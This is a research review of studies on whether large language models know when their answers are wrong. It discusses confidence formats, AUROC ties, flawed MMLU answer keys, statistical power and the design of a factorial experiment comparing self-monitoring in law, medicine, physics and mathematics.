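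Two older studies found worse calibration when models were given answer options. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) used CARE-MI, a set of questions about maternity and infant care, in three formats. Multiple choice had the highest ECE, at 0.426, compared with 0.276 for true-or-false questions. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that models were overconfident on multiple-choice questions and somewhat underconfident on short-answer ones. These disagreements aren't very surprising, because options that raise accuracy will improve an overconfident model's calibration but worsen an underconfident model's.

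Some open questions have many right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* reports that as the number of right answers increases, models become more accurate but their estimated confidence falls. A model asked to name a French river might divide its probability among the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône, and so appear unsure even though any of the three would be right. Most mathematics problems have only one right answer, so switching to open questions could affect mathematics less than other subjects.

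### Factual and reasoning questions in both formats

The best comparison of formats is in Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025). Ackerman started with 447 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, which need reasoning, and 500 short-answer factual questions from SimpleQA. The two sets differ in both the kind of question and the format, so Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA.

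The models played the Delegate Game, in which they didn't have to report any confidence. A model first sees a record of 50 questions that shows how often a teammate answered correctly. For each new question, it then either answers or passes the question to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible, so a model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass along the questions it would get wrong.

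An interim report on this game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, shows that a difference in format can easily look like a difference in subject. Eight of 11 models were more accurate on the GPQA questions they chose to answer than they had been on the full set, compared with only two on SimpleQA. Models therefore seemed to judge their reasoning better than their knowledge of facts.

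Results from the extra versions suggested that format mattered instead. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when they had options to choose from, and most did much worse on the reasoning questions without options. But these results don show that models were worse at recognizing their own uncertainty when they gave short answers. Some models passed on too many questions or too few, which can cancel out the benefit of a good confidence signal. Models also sometimes changed their answers between the first test and the game. An unsure model that guesses again has at least a 25% chance of being right with four options, but almost no chance on a short factual question.

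When the interim report instead correlated each model's decisions with whether its original answers were correct, the results looked much more similar across the four sets of questions.

The later paper tested 17 models and used a similar correlation, but controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's length and topic. It found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (p = 0.32) or between multiple choice and short answers (p = 0.08). All the correlations were weak, at most about 0.3, so a modest effect of format could easily have gone undetected.

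These results count against the idea that models judge recalled facts better than reasoned answers. Ackerman expected people to find it easier to tell whether they know a fact than whether they can solve a problem, but the models had no such advantage with facts. The AUROC of their token probabilities also didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of question (p = 0.11). But GPQA contains only science, and neither set tests professional subjects, the atlas's best domain, so the experiment can't show whether that domain would keep its lead without answer options.

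Ackerman also asked some of the models directly how confident they were. Their ratings depended more than their decisions in the game on signs of difficulty that anyone could see, such as how many college-educated people would probably know the answer. In most cases, the ratings were also less closely related to the models' own uncertainty, as measured by token probabilities. So confidence ratings and game decisions can measure partly different things, even for the same questions.

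### Keep or withdraw

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) uses another kind of confidence question, adapted from research on human memory. Cacioli tested 20 models on 524 questions in six groups, which cover learning, judging claims, social reasoning, attention, comparing quantities and asking for help. One question asks whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After each answer, the model decides whether to keep or withdraw it, and then whether to bet that it is right.

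The main measure, called the withdraw delta, is

$$\Delta=P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{wrong})-P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{right})$$

$\Delta$ is 0 if the model withdraws right and wrong answers equally often, and 1 if it withdraws every wrong answer and keeps every right one. With only two possible responses, the AUROC is $(1+\Delta)/2$.

An early analysis of the battery wrongly concluded that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inverted, with the model keeping its wrong answers and withdrawing its right ones. R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions, but the software recorded each declined question as an answer that the model had kept and bet on, and the marker then counted these as errors. The marker was also unreliable in general. Of the 168 errors it found on the free-text questions across all the models, 83 were right answers according to one recheck and 73 according to a stricter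 one.

In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) dropped the free-text group and reclassified the models on the remaining 452 questions, which all have two options.

| Verdict | Models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew 95% of its right answers |
| Indeterminate | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Kept 96% of their wrong answers, but made too few errors for a firm verdict |
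| Indeterminate | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano | No detectable link between withdrawing an answer and its being wrong |
| Valid | The other 15 | Withdrew wrong answers measurably more often than right ones |

R1 made only six errors and withdrew all six, along with 422 right answers. Its decisions are useless as a filter, but six errors are too few to show whether those decisions track correctness. "Valid" is also a fairly low standard, since GLM-5 met it despite keeping 80% of its wrong answers.

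All 20 models are also in the atlas, but their ranking by AUROC there is unrelated to their ranking on the battery (rank correlation .00). R1 is one extreme case, with unusable decisions on the battery but an AUROC of 0.769 in the atlas. At the opposite extreme, the Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters are Valid on the battery but have AUROCs of only 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565 in the atlas.

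Unreliable atlas scores can't explain this. When the same 20 models stated their confidence on a second sample of MMLU questions, their AUROCs correlated at 0.88 with those in the atlas.

The battery is less reliable. When Cacioli repeatedly reclassified the 20 models using a random half of its questions, only six got their original verdict at least 90% of the time. Such noise weakens any correlation. The battery's questions also cover very different things from MMLU's, which may explain as much of the disagreement as the different way of asking about confidence. The result is a good reason not to use one test to predict the other, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence question.

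Some models also made contradictory decisions about the same answer. R1 withdrew 37% of its right answers while betting that they were right, and Gemma 3 1B did the same with 17%. Such a model may be habitually cautious when deciding whether to withdraw an answer but not when betting on it, rather than basing both decisions on a single judgment of the answer.

### Round numbers and ties

A 0–100 scale offers 101 values, but models use few of them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on MMLU, GSM8K school maths problems and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right, averaged over the three sets. Reports also clustered on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, most were still multiples of five, and on a scale from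 3 to 38, one model gave a number clearly outside the range 21% of the time.

Using so few numbers produces many ties. The AUROC counts a tie the same as a coin toss, even if the model has some internal signal of which answer is better. Suppose this signal follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation for right and wrong answers, and its mean is one standard deviation higher for right answers. The AUROC then depends on how the model reports the signal.

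| What the model reports | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The exact strength of the signal | 0.76 |
| "High" or "low", with the dividing line halfway between the two averages | 0.69 |
| "High" or "low", with "high" for 95% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones | 0.60 |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases. The score drops from 0.69 to 0.60 only because the model answers "high" more often, and this drop is almost as large as the 0.098 gap between the atlas's best and worst domains.

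Gemma 3 1B's poor result in the atlas is probably due in large part to ties, since it reported a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions. Even if every answer with a lower number had been wrong, its AUROC would have been only about 0.53. This may be why a forced choice, such as whether to keep or withdraw an answer, revealed a weak signal that the confidence numbers didn't.

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) found a similar contrast in Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 on 24 questions, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with correctness. When it used a scale from 0 to 100 on 12 other questions, it reported 100 eleven times and 95 once, although the marker accepted only eight of its answers. Both sets were small and their questions differed, so the scale may not be the cause.

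Dai and Wang provide a better test of the scale, because they changed it while keeping the questions the same. They recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which improved the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ for all seven models in that comparison. But they calculate both quantities from confidence and correctness, so the ratio has the circularity that Cacioli identified. Meta-$d'$ itself also rose by 0.03 to 0.12, which is a more meaningful sign of better discrimination. The gain is small, and part of it could come from where the fixed cut-offs of 90% and 95% fall among the numbers the models give most often on each scale.

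Their results also hint at a difference between subjects. In all six models, the three most common confidence ratings accounted for 2 to 4 percentage points more of the answers in mathematics than on MMLU, and meta-$d'$ was 0.13 to 0.20 lower. This fits the idea that more ties cause worse discrimination in mathematics. But only the MMLU questions were multiple-choice, so the answer format could also explain the difference. Marking errors could have affected the comparison too. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the school maths problems right, which is surprisingly low given that Qwen2.5 1.5B, a far weaker model, got 69% in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study.

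In the atlas, a typical model reported confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. Cacioli also screened the models for confidence ratings that were too uninformative to interpret. When Cacioli treated 50 or more as high confidence, 24 of the 33 models failed the screen because they almost never went below 50. With the threshold at 90, 28 passed. A company that let a model answer whenever it reported at least 50% confidence would usually let it answer nearly everything.

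The wording of the confidence prompt also affects the results. Cacioli reanalysed data that Yang and colleagues had released on 11 models, 10 benchmarks and 17 confidence prompts. With the cutoff at 90, between 19% and 60% of the model–benchmark pairs failed the screen, depending on the prompt.

### Could format explain the gap between subjects?

Random guessing can't explain why professional subjects came first. Models got 83% of the professional questions right, the lowest of the six domains, and 92% in the humanities, the highest. If models guessed among all four options whenever they didn't know the answer, and always knew when they were guessing, their AUROC would be 0.97 in professional subjects and 0.99 in the humanities. Lucky guesses should therefore have lowered the AUROC most in professional subjects, though only slightly.

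Eliminating options could have a larger effect. At 83% accuracy, the highest possible AUROC for this kind of model is 0.97 if it guesses among four options and 0.90 if it always narrows the choice to two. If models could eliminate options more easily in science than in law, this alone might produce much of the gap. Nobody seems to have checked whether they can, or whether calculation slips in physics and mathematics make wrong answers look confirmed.

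Ties might also contribute if models give right and wrong answers the same high confidence more often in formal reasoning and science than in professional subjects. This is easier to check because Cacioli has released the individual answers and confidence values behind the atlas.

It is also unknown how the confidence question affects the order of subjects. The battery shows that the order of models can change completely from one test to another, but it has no law, medicine or physics sections to compare. Testing whether the atlas's order stays the same would require asking the same MMLU questions with both a 0–100 scale and a keep-or-withdraw choice, then asking them again without the answer options.

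## How should subject differences be tested across a panel of models?

The atlas found a gap between professional subjects and formal reasoning or natural science, but it couldn't show what causes the gap or whether it would appear with other questions. A better study needs more wrong answers in every subject, questions of similar difficulty, correct answer keys, and models from many developers. It must also vary the possible causes separately, because MMLU's law and physics questions differ in several ways.

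### How many wrong answers are enough?

AUROC is imprecise when a model makes few mistakes. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for this imprecision. They wrote for radiologists who rate scans as normal or abnormal, but the formula works equally well for right and wrong answers. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_R$ right answers and $n_W$ wrong ones, the standard error is

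$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_R-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_W-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_R\,n_W}}$$

Here $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ approximates the chance that two random right answers both have higher confidence than a random wrong one, and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$ approximates the chance that one random right answer has higher confidence than both of two random wrong ones.

In the atlas, a typical model got about 20 of the 250 questions in a domain wrong. If the AUROC is 0.66, $Q_1$ is 0.493 and $Q_2$ is 0.525, so

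$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.22+13.04+1.70}{230\times 20}}\approx 0.057$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.55 to 0.77. Suppose the same model has a true AUROC of 0.76 in another domain, with the same numbers of right and wrong answers. Its standard error in that domain is 0.046, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.057^2+0.046^2}\approx 0.073$. The gap of 0.10 is smaller than its 95% margin of error of 0.14, so one model's answers are not enough to detect it reliably.

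Power is the chance that a study will detect a gap that really exists. For a true gap $\delta$ and the usual 5% significance level, it is approximately

$$\text{power}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-1.96\sqrt{2}\,\text{SE}_1}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\text{SE}_1$ and $\text{SE}_2$ are the standard errors in the weaker and stronger domains, and $\Phi$ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. The table applies this to one model with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.76.

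| Wrong answers per domain | Right answers per domain | SE at AUROC 0.66 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 230 | 0.057 | 21% |
| 50 | 575 | 0.036 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,150 | 0.025 | 82% |
| 100 | 150 | 0.034 | 55% |
| 200 | 300 | 0.024 | 85% |

About 100 errors per domain are enough for 80% power only if there are also many right answers. Harder questions reduce the number of questions needed. If a model gets 60% right, 500 questions per domain give 85% power, while if it gets 92% right, 1,250 give slightly less.

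MMLU is too easy for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 got 95% of its atlas questions right, and at that rate it would make only about 75 errors on all 1,532 natural science questions available to Cacioli. The study should therefore use harder questions rather than just more of MMLU.

*Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) notes that the formula also assumes no two confidence values tie, and that it can understate the variance. Ties don't always matter much. If a model's confidence is always either "high" or "low", and is "high" for 95% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, its AUROC is 0.66. With 20 errors, the standard error of that AUROC is 0.054, close to the formula's 0.057.

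A study can also fail because a model nearly always gives the same confidence rating. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), only 3% to 13% of numerical confidence ratings were below the top of the scale, and these few ratings produced AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68. A small pilot would show whether the chosen models use enough of the scale, and researchers could resample the pilot results to check the planned sample size.

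### Matching subjects on difficulty

Mixing easy and hard questions can raise AUROC within one subject, just as mixing subjects can. Suppose a law exam has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. A model reports 95% confidence on every easy question and gets 98 right. It reports 75% on every hard question and gets 60 right. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each group but about 0.79 across all 200 questions.

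On the whole exam, it has 158 right answers and 42 wrong ones, which make 6,636 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 98 × 40 = 3,920 pairs, and 98 × 2 + 60 × 40 = 2,596 pairs tie. The AUROC is therefore

$$\frac{3{,}920+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2{,}596}{6{,}636}\approx 0.79$$

Now suppose a physics exam has 200 questions of equal difficulty. The model gives 85% confidence to every answer and also gets 158 right, but its AUROC is 0.5. It is no worse at judging its answers in physics than in law. Its AUROC is higher in law only because the easier and harder questions there are easy to tell apart. The exams need the same spread of difficulty, not just the same average accuracy, which these two already have.

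In the atlas, Cacioli ranked 47 subjects by the AUROC within each one. The average rank was 19.6 for professional subjects, 21.1 for science and 28.8 for formal reasoning. Since science ranked almost level with the professional subjects, part of the professional lead over science might come from mixing easy subjects with hard ones, though these ranks are too noisy to establish that.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Grimbly gave seven open models MMLU questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC of their token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions to equalize accuracy, the English AUROC fell almost to the African-language level.

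When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained. But the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of English difficulty, so the questions may have been harder for them in those languages.

As a control, Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until accuracy matched. This should leave AUROC unchanged on average, because it doesn't alter how confidence is distributed among correct answers or among wrong ones. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't reduce AUROC by itself, but AUROC does depend on which questions the model gets wrong.

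A comparison of subjects could use the same approach:

1. Give all the questions to a separate group of models and record the share that gets each one wrong.
2. Sort the questions from all subjects into, say, five bands of difficulty.
3. Choose the same number of questions from each band in every subject.
4. Calculate AUROC within each band, then average the bands using the same weights $w_k$ in every subject:

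$$\text{matched AUROC}_d=\sum_{k} w_k\,\text{AUROC}_{d,k}$$

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) also uses the error rate of a population of models to measure difficulty. This population needs to be separate from the tested models, because otherwise a tested model's own mistakes would help decide which questions count as hard. Grimbly used the records of up to 5,226 leaderboard models, none of which were among those tested.

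Five wide difficulty bands are better than ten narrow ones here. With 100 errors in a domain, the easiest of ten bands might contain no errors, which would leave its AUROC undefined. But difficulty still varies within wide bands, so researchers should check that a different number of bands gives a similar result.

Matching questions on difficulty leaves out part of self-monitoring, which includes recognising that a question is hard. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that this may be most of the self-monitoring that models can do. A hospital deciding which answers to check benefits from that ability and should look at the ordinary AUROC. The matched AUROC is better for finding out why subjects differ. Grimbly recommends reporting both.

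### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key makes justified confidence look like overconfidence, as in the Humanity's Last Exam example, and lowers a model's AUROC.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions have a flaw, such as unclear wording, two right answers or a wrong answer key. The checked questions are known as MMLU-Redux.

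| Subject | Flawed questions per 100 | Wrong keys per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 |
| Formal logic | 13 | 1 |
| Abstract algebra | 9 | 6 |
| Professional medicine | 1 | 0 |
| College physics | 0 | 0 |

Removing flawed questions can change a model's score greatly. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on only the sound ones.

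The table below combines the subjects into three groups, weighted by their number of questions in MMLU. The groups only approximate the atlas's domains.

| Group | Flawed questions | Wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Professional law, medicine, accounting and psychology | 11.9% | 1.6% |
| Physics, chemistry, biology and astronomy | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Mathematics, statistics and formal logic | 3.8% | 1.8% |

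Wrong keys are about twice as common in science as in the professional subjects. College chemistry alone accounts for half of the science figure, so a quick first check would be to remove it from the atlas and recalculate the science score.

The size of the distortion is easy to estimate. A right answer that the key marks wrong tends to have the same confidence as other right answers, so comparing it with them gives an AUROC of about 0.5. If a model appears to make $E$ errors, and $W$ of them are really right answers, then

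$$A_{\text{real}}\approx\frac{E\,A_{\text{observed}}-0.5\,W}{E-W}$$

About seven of 250 science questions would have a wrong answer key. If a model has 20 apparent errors in science and an observed AUROC of 0.66, but seven of those errors are due to wrong keys, its real AUROC is about 0.75. In the professional subjects, a model with 43 apparent errors, four of them due to wrong keys, and an observed AUROC of 0.75 has a real AUROC of about 0.78. Correcting for the wrong keys shrinks the gap between the subjects from 0.09 to 0.03.

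But this leaves out questions with more than one right answer, which made up 11 of the 100 checked in professional law. If models choose the right answer that the key rejects on half of these questions, about seven more of the professional errors are really correct answers marked wrong. The real AUROC there would then rise to about 0.84, and the gap would return to 0.09.

These estimates are rough. Models may be less confident on flawed questions, and Gema and colleagues found signs that models had memorised some of MMLU's wrong answers. Still, faulty questions could be creating much of the gap between science and professional subjects, or hiding some of it, and the only way to find out is to check the questions.

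MMLU-Redux would be a good start, but it has only 753 sound questions in the eight science subjects, so experts would need to check more questions. They should check them without seeing the models' answers. If they checked only the questions that strong models got wrong, they would correct the wrong keys that lowered the models' scores and miss those that raised them. When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that doesn't prove the key is wrong, because models often make the same mistake.

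### Related models and shared questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

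Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key probably explain part of this agreement, since two models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in rough numerical estimates. With the influence of extreme values reduced, two models' average errors on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7. Models from the same family didn't have noticeably more similar errors than models from different families, so choosing models from different families may not remove the problem.

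Shared questions cause a problem too. If the 250 physics questions happen to include several that mislead every model, the physics score falls for the whole panel, and testing more models doesn't average out this bad luck. With $M$ models, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}}=\text{SE}_{\text{one model}}\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the chance errors in two models' gaps. The table shows the 95% margin of error, starting from the standard error of 0.073 for one model with 20 errors per domain.

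| Correlation $\rho$ | 33 models, 250 questions per domain | 330 models, 250 questions | 33 models, 1,250 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.025 | ±0.008 | ±0.011 |
| 0.1 | ±0.051 | ±0.046 | ±0.023 |
| 0.3 | ±0.081 | ±0.079 | ±0.036 |
| 0.5 | ±0.103 | ±0.102 | ±0.046 |

Even with a small correlation, using five times as many questions helps far more than using ten times as many models. The 95% interval for the atlas's gap of 0.098 extends about 0.03 either side, which is about as narrow as the table gives for zero correlation. The interval therefore probably leaves out the chance variation that comes from giving all the models the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap would no longer be statistically significant.

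Nobody seems to have estimated $\rho$ for the atlas, but researchers could do so from its released answers. They could draw a random sample of the questions, use the same sample for every model, recalculate the average gap, and repeat this many times. Grimbly resampled questions in this way.

Related models are less of a problem for the atlas's result. Cacioli found that patterns of strong and weak domains were more similar within model families than between them, with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.09. The strictest way to allow for this is to treat each developer as a single observation, as the table does with Cacioli's AUROCs. The table leaves out GPT-oss-120B because most of its confidence values were missing.

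| Developer | Models | Professional AUROC minus the average of formal reasoning and science |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 0.10 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.05 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 4 | 0.04 |
| Zhipu | 1 | 0.02 |

The gap is positive for all six developers and averages 0.07, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.11, so the result doesn't depend on counting many similar models from Google and Anthropic. The three Chinese developers have the smallest gaps. Gema and colleagues note that MMLU's law and accounting questions assume US rules, which might partly explain the smaller gaps, but there are too few developers to tell.

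A sensible panel for a new study would include two or three models from each of at least six developers. The money needed to add more models from the same developers could be spent on more questions instead.

### A regression for all the answers

A mixed regression can analyse every answer together while allowing for differences between questions, models and families. "Mixed" means that it combines effects the researchers want to measure, such as the effect of the domain, with random variation between particular questions or models. A suitable version is

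$$\log\frac{P_{mi}}{1-P_{mi}}=\alpha_d+\gamma_d\,\bar c_i+\beta_d\,(c_{mi}-\bar c_i)+u_i+a_m+f_g$$

Here $P_{mi}$ is the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly, $c_{mi}$ is its confidence, and $\bar c_i$ is the average confidence of all the models on that question. The terms $\alpha_d$, $u_i$, $a_m$ and $f_g$ account for differences in domain difficulty, question difficulty, model ability and model family ability, respectively. Models use confidence scales differently, so researchers should first convert each model's confidence values into ranks.

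The formula splits confidence into a part that models share and a part specific to each model. $\gamma_d$ measures whether models get more answers right on questions they are all confident about. $\beta_d$ measures whether a model that is more confident than the others about a question is also more likely to get it right. If Moran and Whiting are correct that models mostly agree on which questions are hard, $\beta_d$ will be close to zero in every domain, and any gap between subjects will appear in $\gamma_d$.

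The two slopes should also be allowed to vary between models, families and subjects within a domain. Otherwise the regression assumes that confidence is equally informative in, for example, every model and every branch of physics, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

The slopes don't replace AUROC, because they also depend on how widely a model's confidence varies in each domain. A simpler regression uses the AUROCs themselves. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) fitted one to 2,160 combinations of model and language, with a separate intercept for each model. It then repeated the regression for each of the ten models and checked whether the results agreed. A study of subject differences should do the same for each developer.

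### An experiment to separate the causes

A gap that remains after all these checks could still have several causes. A factorial experiment tests every combination of several conditions, so it can measure the effect of each condition and whether that effect depends on the others. This experiment would have four conditions, each with two versions, and would be run in law, medicine, physics and mathematics.

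The first is whether the question requires recall or derivation. In chemistry, for example, a recall question might ask for the acidity constant of acetic acid, and a derivation question might supply that constant and ask for the acidity of a solution. Derivation questions should supply the facts they depend on, because otherwise a model could fail them through poor recall. In law, a recall question might ask for a filing deadline, and a derivation question might state the deadline rule and ask whether someone in an invented case had met the deadline. People who haven't seen the results should sort the questions into the two types.

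The second is whether the model chooses from four options or writes its own answer. The third is whether it answers immediately or after written reasoning. Reasoning models often start solving a problem when asked how confident they are, so to get immediate answers, researchers should switch off the model's reasoning, allow only an answer and a confidence score, and check that it wrote nothing else. In every condition, the model should give its confidence after answering, so that the timing stays the same.

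The last factor is whether the content is common or rare in the training text. Measuring this requires models whose training text is public, such as OLMo. For recall questions, researchers can count the relevant documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did. For derivation questions, they can count documents that explain the method.

Common facts may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency, so a stronger test would control frequency directly. Researchers could invent facts and rules, randomly choose which appear 10 times and which appear 1,000 times in a small model's training text, and then test the model on both. Park and colleagues have trained a model on fictional events, so this is practical on a small scale.

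Each subject needs four sets of questions, because a question tests either recall or derivation and is either common or rare. With 500 questions per set, the four subjects need 8,000 questions. Every model answers each question four times in separate conversations, once for each combination of with or without answer options and with or without reasoning, which makes 32,000 answers per model.

Using the same questions in all four versions makes those comparisons more precise. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study comparing two medical tests on the same patients needed 49% to 68% fewer patients when the tests' results had a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.3. The reduction may be smaller here because a patient's true condition is the same for both tests, while a model can get a question right with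 answer options and wrong without them.

This saving isn't available for comparisons between subjects, because each subject needs its own questions. The experiment is least precise for testing whether an effect differs between subjects, for example whether derivation hurts self-monitoring more in physics than in law. That comparison uses four sets of questions, so it needs about twice as many questions per set as a comparison of two sets for the same precision. With 500 questions per set and 60% accuracy, a test on one model would have only about a 54% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, so the test has to use the whole panel.

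Written reasoning also changes which mistakes remain, so AUROC might rise either because the model doubts its wrong answers more or because it makes fewer confident mistakes. Cacioli separated these two effects when comparing generations of models. AUROC rose from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B mainly because the newer model corrected 83% of the older one's confident errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but its confidence in the rest fell by an average of 7.9 points. The same calculation, applied to answers with and without written reasoning, would separate the two effects in each subject.

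### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More training text improves self-monitoring | Higher AUROC for common content than for equally difficult rare content | Subjects differ just as much when their content is equally common |
| Recall leaves a clearer internal trace | Higher AUROC for recall than for derivation within every subject, especially in immediate answers | No difference between recall and derivation within a subject |
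| Long derivations hide mistakes | AUROC falls as the number of steps rises | The number of steps makes no difference |
| Answer options mislead the model | Removing the options raises AUROC more in physics and mathematics than in law | The gap is the same with and without options |
| The gap comes from MMLU's questions | The gap disappears after matching difficulty and correcting the keys | The gap remains in every format |
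| The subject itself matters | The gap remains when all the other conditions are equal | Some combination of the other conditions removes it |

The recall and long-derivation explanations both predict a lower AUROC for derivation than for recall. To separate them, the study should include derivations of one, two, four and eight steps. If the problem is the lack of a recall trace, even one-step derivations should have a lower AUROC than recall questions, and extra steps should lower it only a little more. If the problem is that mistakes are harder to notice in long derivations, AUROC should be about the same for recall questions and one-step derivations, then fall gradually as steps are added.

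Either effect would have to be large to explain the gap in the atlas. Suppose 80% of professional questions and 20% of formal questions require recall, and the two domains are otherwise similar. A difference of 0.10 between recall and derivation would produce a gap of only about 0.06 between the domains. Explaining the full gap of 0.098 would take a difference of about 0.16. Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions, though that study could easily have missed a modest one.

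The explanations can also be true together. For example, answer options might mislead models only when the models calculate an answer, which would lower AUROC for derivation questions with options but for no other combination of question type and format. An experiment that changed only the format or only the type of question could miss this effect.

### Preregistration and new questions

The researchers should publish their plan before collecting the answers. The plan should name one main comparison, such as professional subjects against the average of formal reasoning and science, using checked questions of matched difficulty. Six domains allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If these were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be 54%.

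The plan should also state the largest gap that would count as unimportant. If that limit is 0.05 and the whole 95% interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the study provides good evidence against a larger gap. Without a limit, this result would be hard to distinguish from a failure to find a gap because the study was too small to detect one.

Rules for handling unreadable answers can affect a study's results. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, the software couldn't read the confidence value for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones, so discarding them removes right answers more often than wrong ones. Replacing missing values with a default number is worse, because it adds confidence ratings that the model never gave. A study should report how many values are missing in each subject and check whether its result changes under different assumptions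 about them.

Preregistration can't prevent every mistake. Cacioli preregistered the signal-detection study of trivia questions but still had to replace the planned measure and correct the marking. The released data made it possible to redo the analysis. In a study with written answers, people should check a sample of the marking in every subject and format before anyone looks at the AUROCs.

Finally, the study needs a second set of questions that played no part in its design. Cacioli suggests GPQA, which could show whether physics, chemistry and biology differ. But GPQA contains only science questions, so testing the main comparison would require adding new professional and mathematics questions of similar difficulty, preferably written after the models' training cutoffs.

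They should also expect a smaller gap than the atlas found. Cacioli's 0.098 is the difference between the highest and lowest of six averages, so chance probably widened it. A gap half as large takes about four times as many questions to detect, so a repeat study planned to detect a gap of 0.098 could easily miss a smaller but real one.
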